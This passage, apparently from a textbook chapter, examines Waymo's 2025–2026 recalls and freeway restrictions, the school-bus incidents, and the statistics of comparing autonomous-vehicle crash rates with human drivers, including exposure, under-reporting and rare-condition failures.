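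California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo replied that nobody had been injured near the Highway 101 site and there had been no collisions, and it paused freeway driving elsewhere to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

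Waymo then filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles, and had no permanent fix at the end of November. It filed a second recall at the same time because its cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault it had corrected with software before filing. A system has to recognise that a lane closure overrides the painted lane and that an officer's raised hand overrides a green light. This resembles the concept shift defined earlier, in which nearly the same view calls for a different answer.

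### Waymo and school buses

In Texas and many other states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could now determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. The car had detected the bus and at first responded correctly, but the software then mispredicted the bus's intentions and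 put keeping out of the way above the duty to wait.

Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined, so this recall file includes no operating restrictions like those for floods and freeways.

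A later incident in Austin had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

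The car had detected enough to stop, and the system's uncertainty was high enough to trigger a request for help. A person then gave the wrong interpretation. Fixing the previous autumn's prediction fault could not have prevented this, although the two failures would look the same to someone on the pavement. Five human-driven cars passed the same bus during that stop, so human drivers are a low standard for this task.

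In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted in its earlier investigation happened after the date on which Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin district had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

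Such a majority shows that the update didn't end the problem, but not that it had no effect. The first known incident was on 22 September 2025, only eight weeks before the update was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there had been 10 incidents in those eight weeks and 15 in the next 25 weeks of school, 60% would have come after the update, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by about half, from 1.25 to 0.6. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA treats the total as confidential, so the real figures are unavailable. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That may reflect better driving, but there may also have been incidents that led to no citation.

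### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo responded to the floods and the construction zones by narrowing its operational design domain, the conditions in which it allows its cars to drive. The table lists the 2026 restrictions.

| Start | Restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Limits on freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents | Waymo improved its handling of closures; new incidents near San Francisco on 18 May |
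| 20 April | No driving on faster roads when and where the flood risk is raised | Waymo was still developing a permanent fix in May |
| 19 May | New limits on freeway driving | Software updates from 16 June; freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
| 11 November | No freeway driving in California, by order of the DMV | Waymo extended the pause to all its markets |

A restriction takes effect quickly and can work before anyone knows the cause of a fault. In May, Waymo limited freeway driving until it could identify the causes of the incidents. But restrictions also reduce service. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the November pause affected every area where Waymo had used freeways: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

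How well a restriction works depends on how easily the company can tell when it applies. Freeways are fixed and mapped, so a car can avoid them with near certainty. Floods are harder, because Waymo has to predict from weather data and past experience which roads will have standing water, and a blocked drain can flood a road that no map marks as risky. Fog and glare are harder still for a car with only cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's detector failed to recognise these conditions or warn the driver in time.

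Restricting operation can also move risk elsewhere. A robotaxi that can't use the freeway takes city streets, where it meets more pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. The overall effect on safety depends on how the car performs on both kinds of road. The restriction also doesn't make the cars better at recognising cones, so the weakness remains when the restriction ends unless the software has changed.

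### Crash rates and exposure

Investigations describe particular failures but can't show how common they are. For that, researchers divide the number of crashes by the distance driven, which they call exposure:

crash rate = crashes / miles driven

Crash rate comparisons depend strongly on which crashes and miles are counted. A fair comparison uses data from human drivers on the same kinds of road, in the same places and ideally at the same times, because the risk per mile in a city centre at midnight differs from the risk on a rural motorway at noon.

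Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers reports. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that the company also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (a reduction of about 92%) when it announced the school-bus recall.

The most detailed of these comparisons is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It compares Waymo's crash rates, based on the company's reports to NHTSA, with human crash rates for similar vehicles, roads and locations. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with injuries, with airbag deployment and with suspected serious injuries. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%).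 Waymo's cars did not have a significantly higher rate than human drivers for any of the 11 crash types.

Waymo conducted this study of its own cars and supplied the mileage, so it is not independent. But the law requires companies to report the crashes, and the reduction is so large that fairly big errors in the human benchmark would not erase it. If the true human rate of intersection crashes were half the estimate, the reduction would still be 92%. The study divides crashes by type, such as intersection or cyclist, but not by weather or light, which is its main limitation for judging how the cars handle changing conditions.

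### Under-reporting

People often don't report minor crashes to the police. Suppose human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles, of which the police record 2, and an automated fleet has 1 and reports it. The fleet's crash rate is 67% lower than the true human rate, but only 50% lower than the rate in police records. Researchers can adjust for unreported crashes, but the adjustment is an estimate. Comparisons of serious crashes are more reliable because few go unrecorded, but these crashes are rare, so it takes longer to get precise results.

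Companies can under-report as well. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months afterwards. When NHTSA (2025) opened a separate inquiry into late reports, Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection fault that it said it had fixed.

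With driver assistance, it is also hard to decide whether the system was in use during a crash, because the driver may grab the wheel, or the software may hand over control, a second before impact. In the visibility investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before it, so that a last-moment disengagement does not exclude the crash.

Even complete reports may be of little use to outsiders. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three deaths in crashes where a Tesla system was reportedly engaged, and notes that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. A report that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

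Calculating a crash rate from the nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility would require the distance that FSD has covered in glare, fog and dust. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. Tesla's answer would be enough to calculate an overall crash rate for FSD, but not its rate in poor visibility.

### Dawn, dusk and turns

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) separated crashes by conditions, comparing 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Vehicles with automated driving systems appeared safer than human drivers in most situations, but their estimated risk was 5.25 times the human level at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times while turning.

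The result for dawn and dusk fits a concern about perception. The sun is low, glare is common, and the light is between the day and night scenes that make up most training sets. However, the study used only records of crashes and had no mileage for each condition. In its simplest form, a comparison of this kind measures an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (automated crashes at twilight / automated crashes at other times) / (human crashes at twilight / human crashes at other times)

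The ratio can be high just because automated vehicles drive more at twilight. Suppose they have half the human crash rate at every hour of the day, but cover 20% of their miles at twilight, compared with 5% for people. The odds ratio is then

(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 4.75

although the automated vehicles are safer at twilight too. Turning has the same problem, since robotaxis on city streets probably turn more often per mile than the average driver, who also uses motorways. The study's favourable results are equally uncertain, because a low odds ratio could come from driving less in those conditions.

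The large reduction in intersection crashes that Kusano and colleagues found seems to conflict with the finding about turns, but differences between the two studies could explain this. Abdel-Aty and Ding combined vehicles from many developers, whereas Kusano and colleagues studied only Waymo's driverless cars. The crash categories also differ, since many intersection crashes involve a car going straight ahead. On intersections, the Waymo study is stronger evidence about Waymo because it measures crashes per mile. It doesn't settle the question of dawn and dusk, which would require recording both crashes and miles by the position of the sun.

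### A good average with a rare failure

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average but much more dangerous in one uncommon condition. The rates in this table are invented and are given in injury crashes per million miles.

| Conditions | Share of miles | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Dense fog | 0.5% | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| All | 100% | 2.02 | 0.30 |

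The fleet crashes 85% less often than human drivers overall, but more than three times as often in fog. Over 100 million miles it would have about 30 crashes, ten of them in fog. The excess in fog would be visible only if the crashes were sorted by weather.

If the company then expanded to a city where 5% of driving is in fog, the fleet's average would rise to 1.19 and the human average to 2.2. The fleet's advantage would shrink from 85% to 46% even though the cars had not changed. This is another example of subpopulation shift, measured in crashes instead of wrong labels, so a safety record in Phoenix may not hold in a wetter or foggier place.

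A clean record in a rare condition is also weak evidence. If a fleet drives n miles without a crash, the data are consistent at the 95% level with any rate up to about 3/n crashes per mile. Suppose 0.1% of a fleet's 100 million miles, or 100,000 miles, were in dense fog. With no crashes in those miles, the true rate could still be as high as about 30 per million miles, fifteen times the ordinary human rate in the table. A fleet therefore needs a very large total mileage before it has driven many miles in any one rare condition.

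When a fleet drives enough miles, even rare failures are almost certain to occur. Waymo's cars had covered 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, a mistake that occurs once per million miles would happen about twice a week. NHTSA cited this mileage when it judged that the school-bus incident behind its first inquiry was probably not the only one.

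The incidents behind most of Waymo's recalls would not affect a crash rate. The 12 school-bus citations and the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November involved no collisions, so they add nothing to the crash rates used in comparisons with human drivers. The cars may have avoided collisions partly because they could still detect and avoid people while breaking the rule, as Waymo says of the school-bus cases, and partly by luck, since a child who runs out from behind a bus leaves little time to stop. Investigators can examine such incidents before anyone is hurt, whereas a crash rate changes only after a crash.

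Failures in a fleet also tend to come in groups. Of the 24 freeway incidents for which the two construction-zone recalls give dates or periods, 15 happened on three days: five in Phoenix on 19 April, seven near San Francisco on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software and sensors are likely to make the same mistake at the same place until someone closes the road to them, whereas a confusing row of cones misleads some human drivers and not others. Confidence intervals calculated as if crashes were independent can therefore be too narrow, because one unfamiliar layout could cause several crashes in a night.
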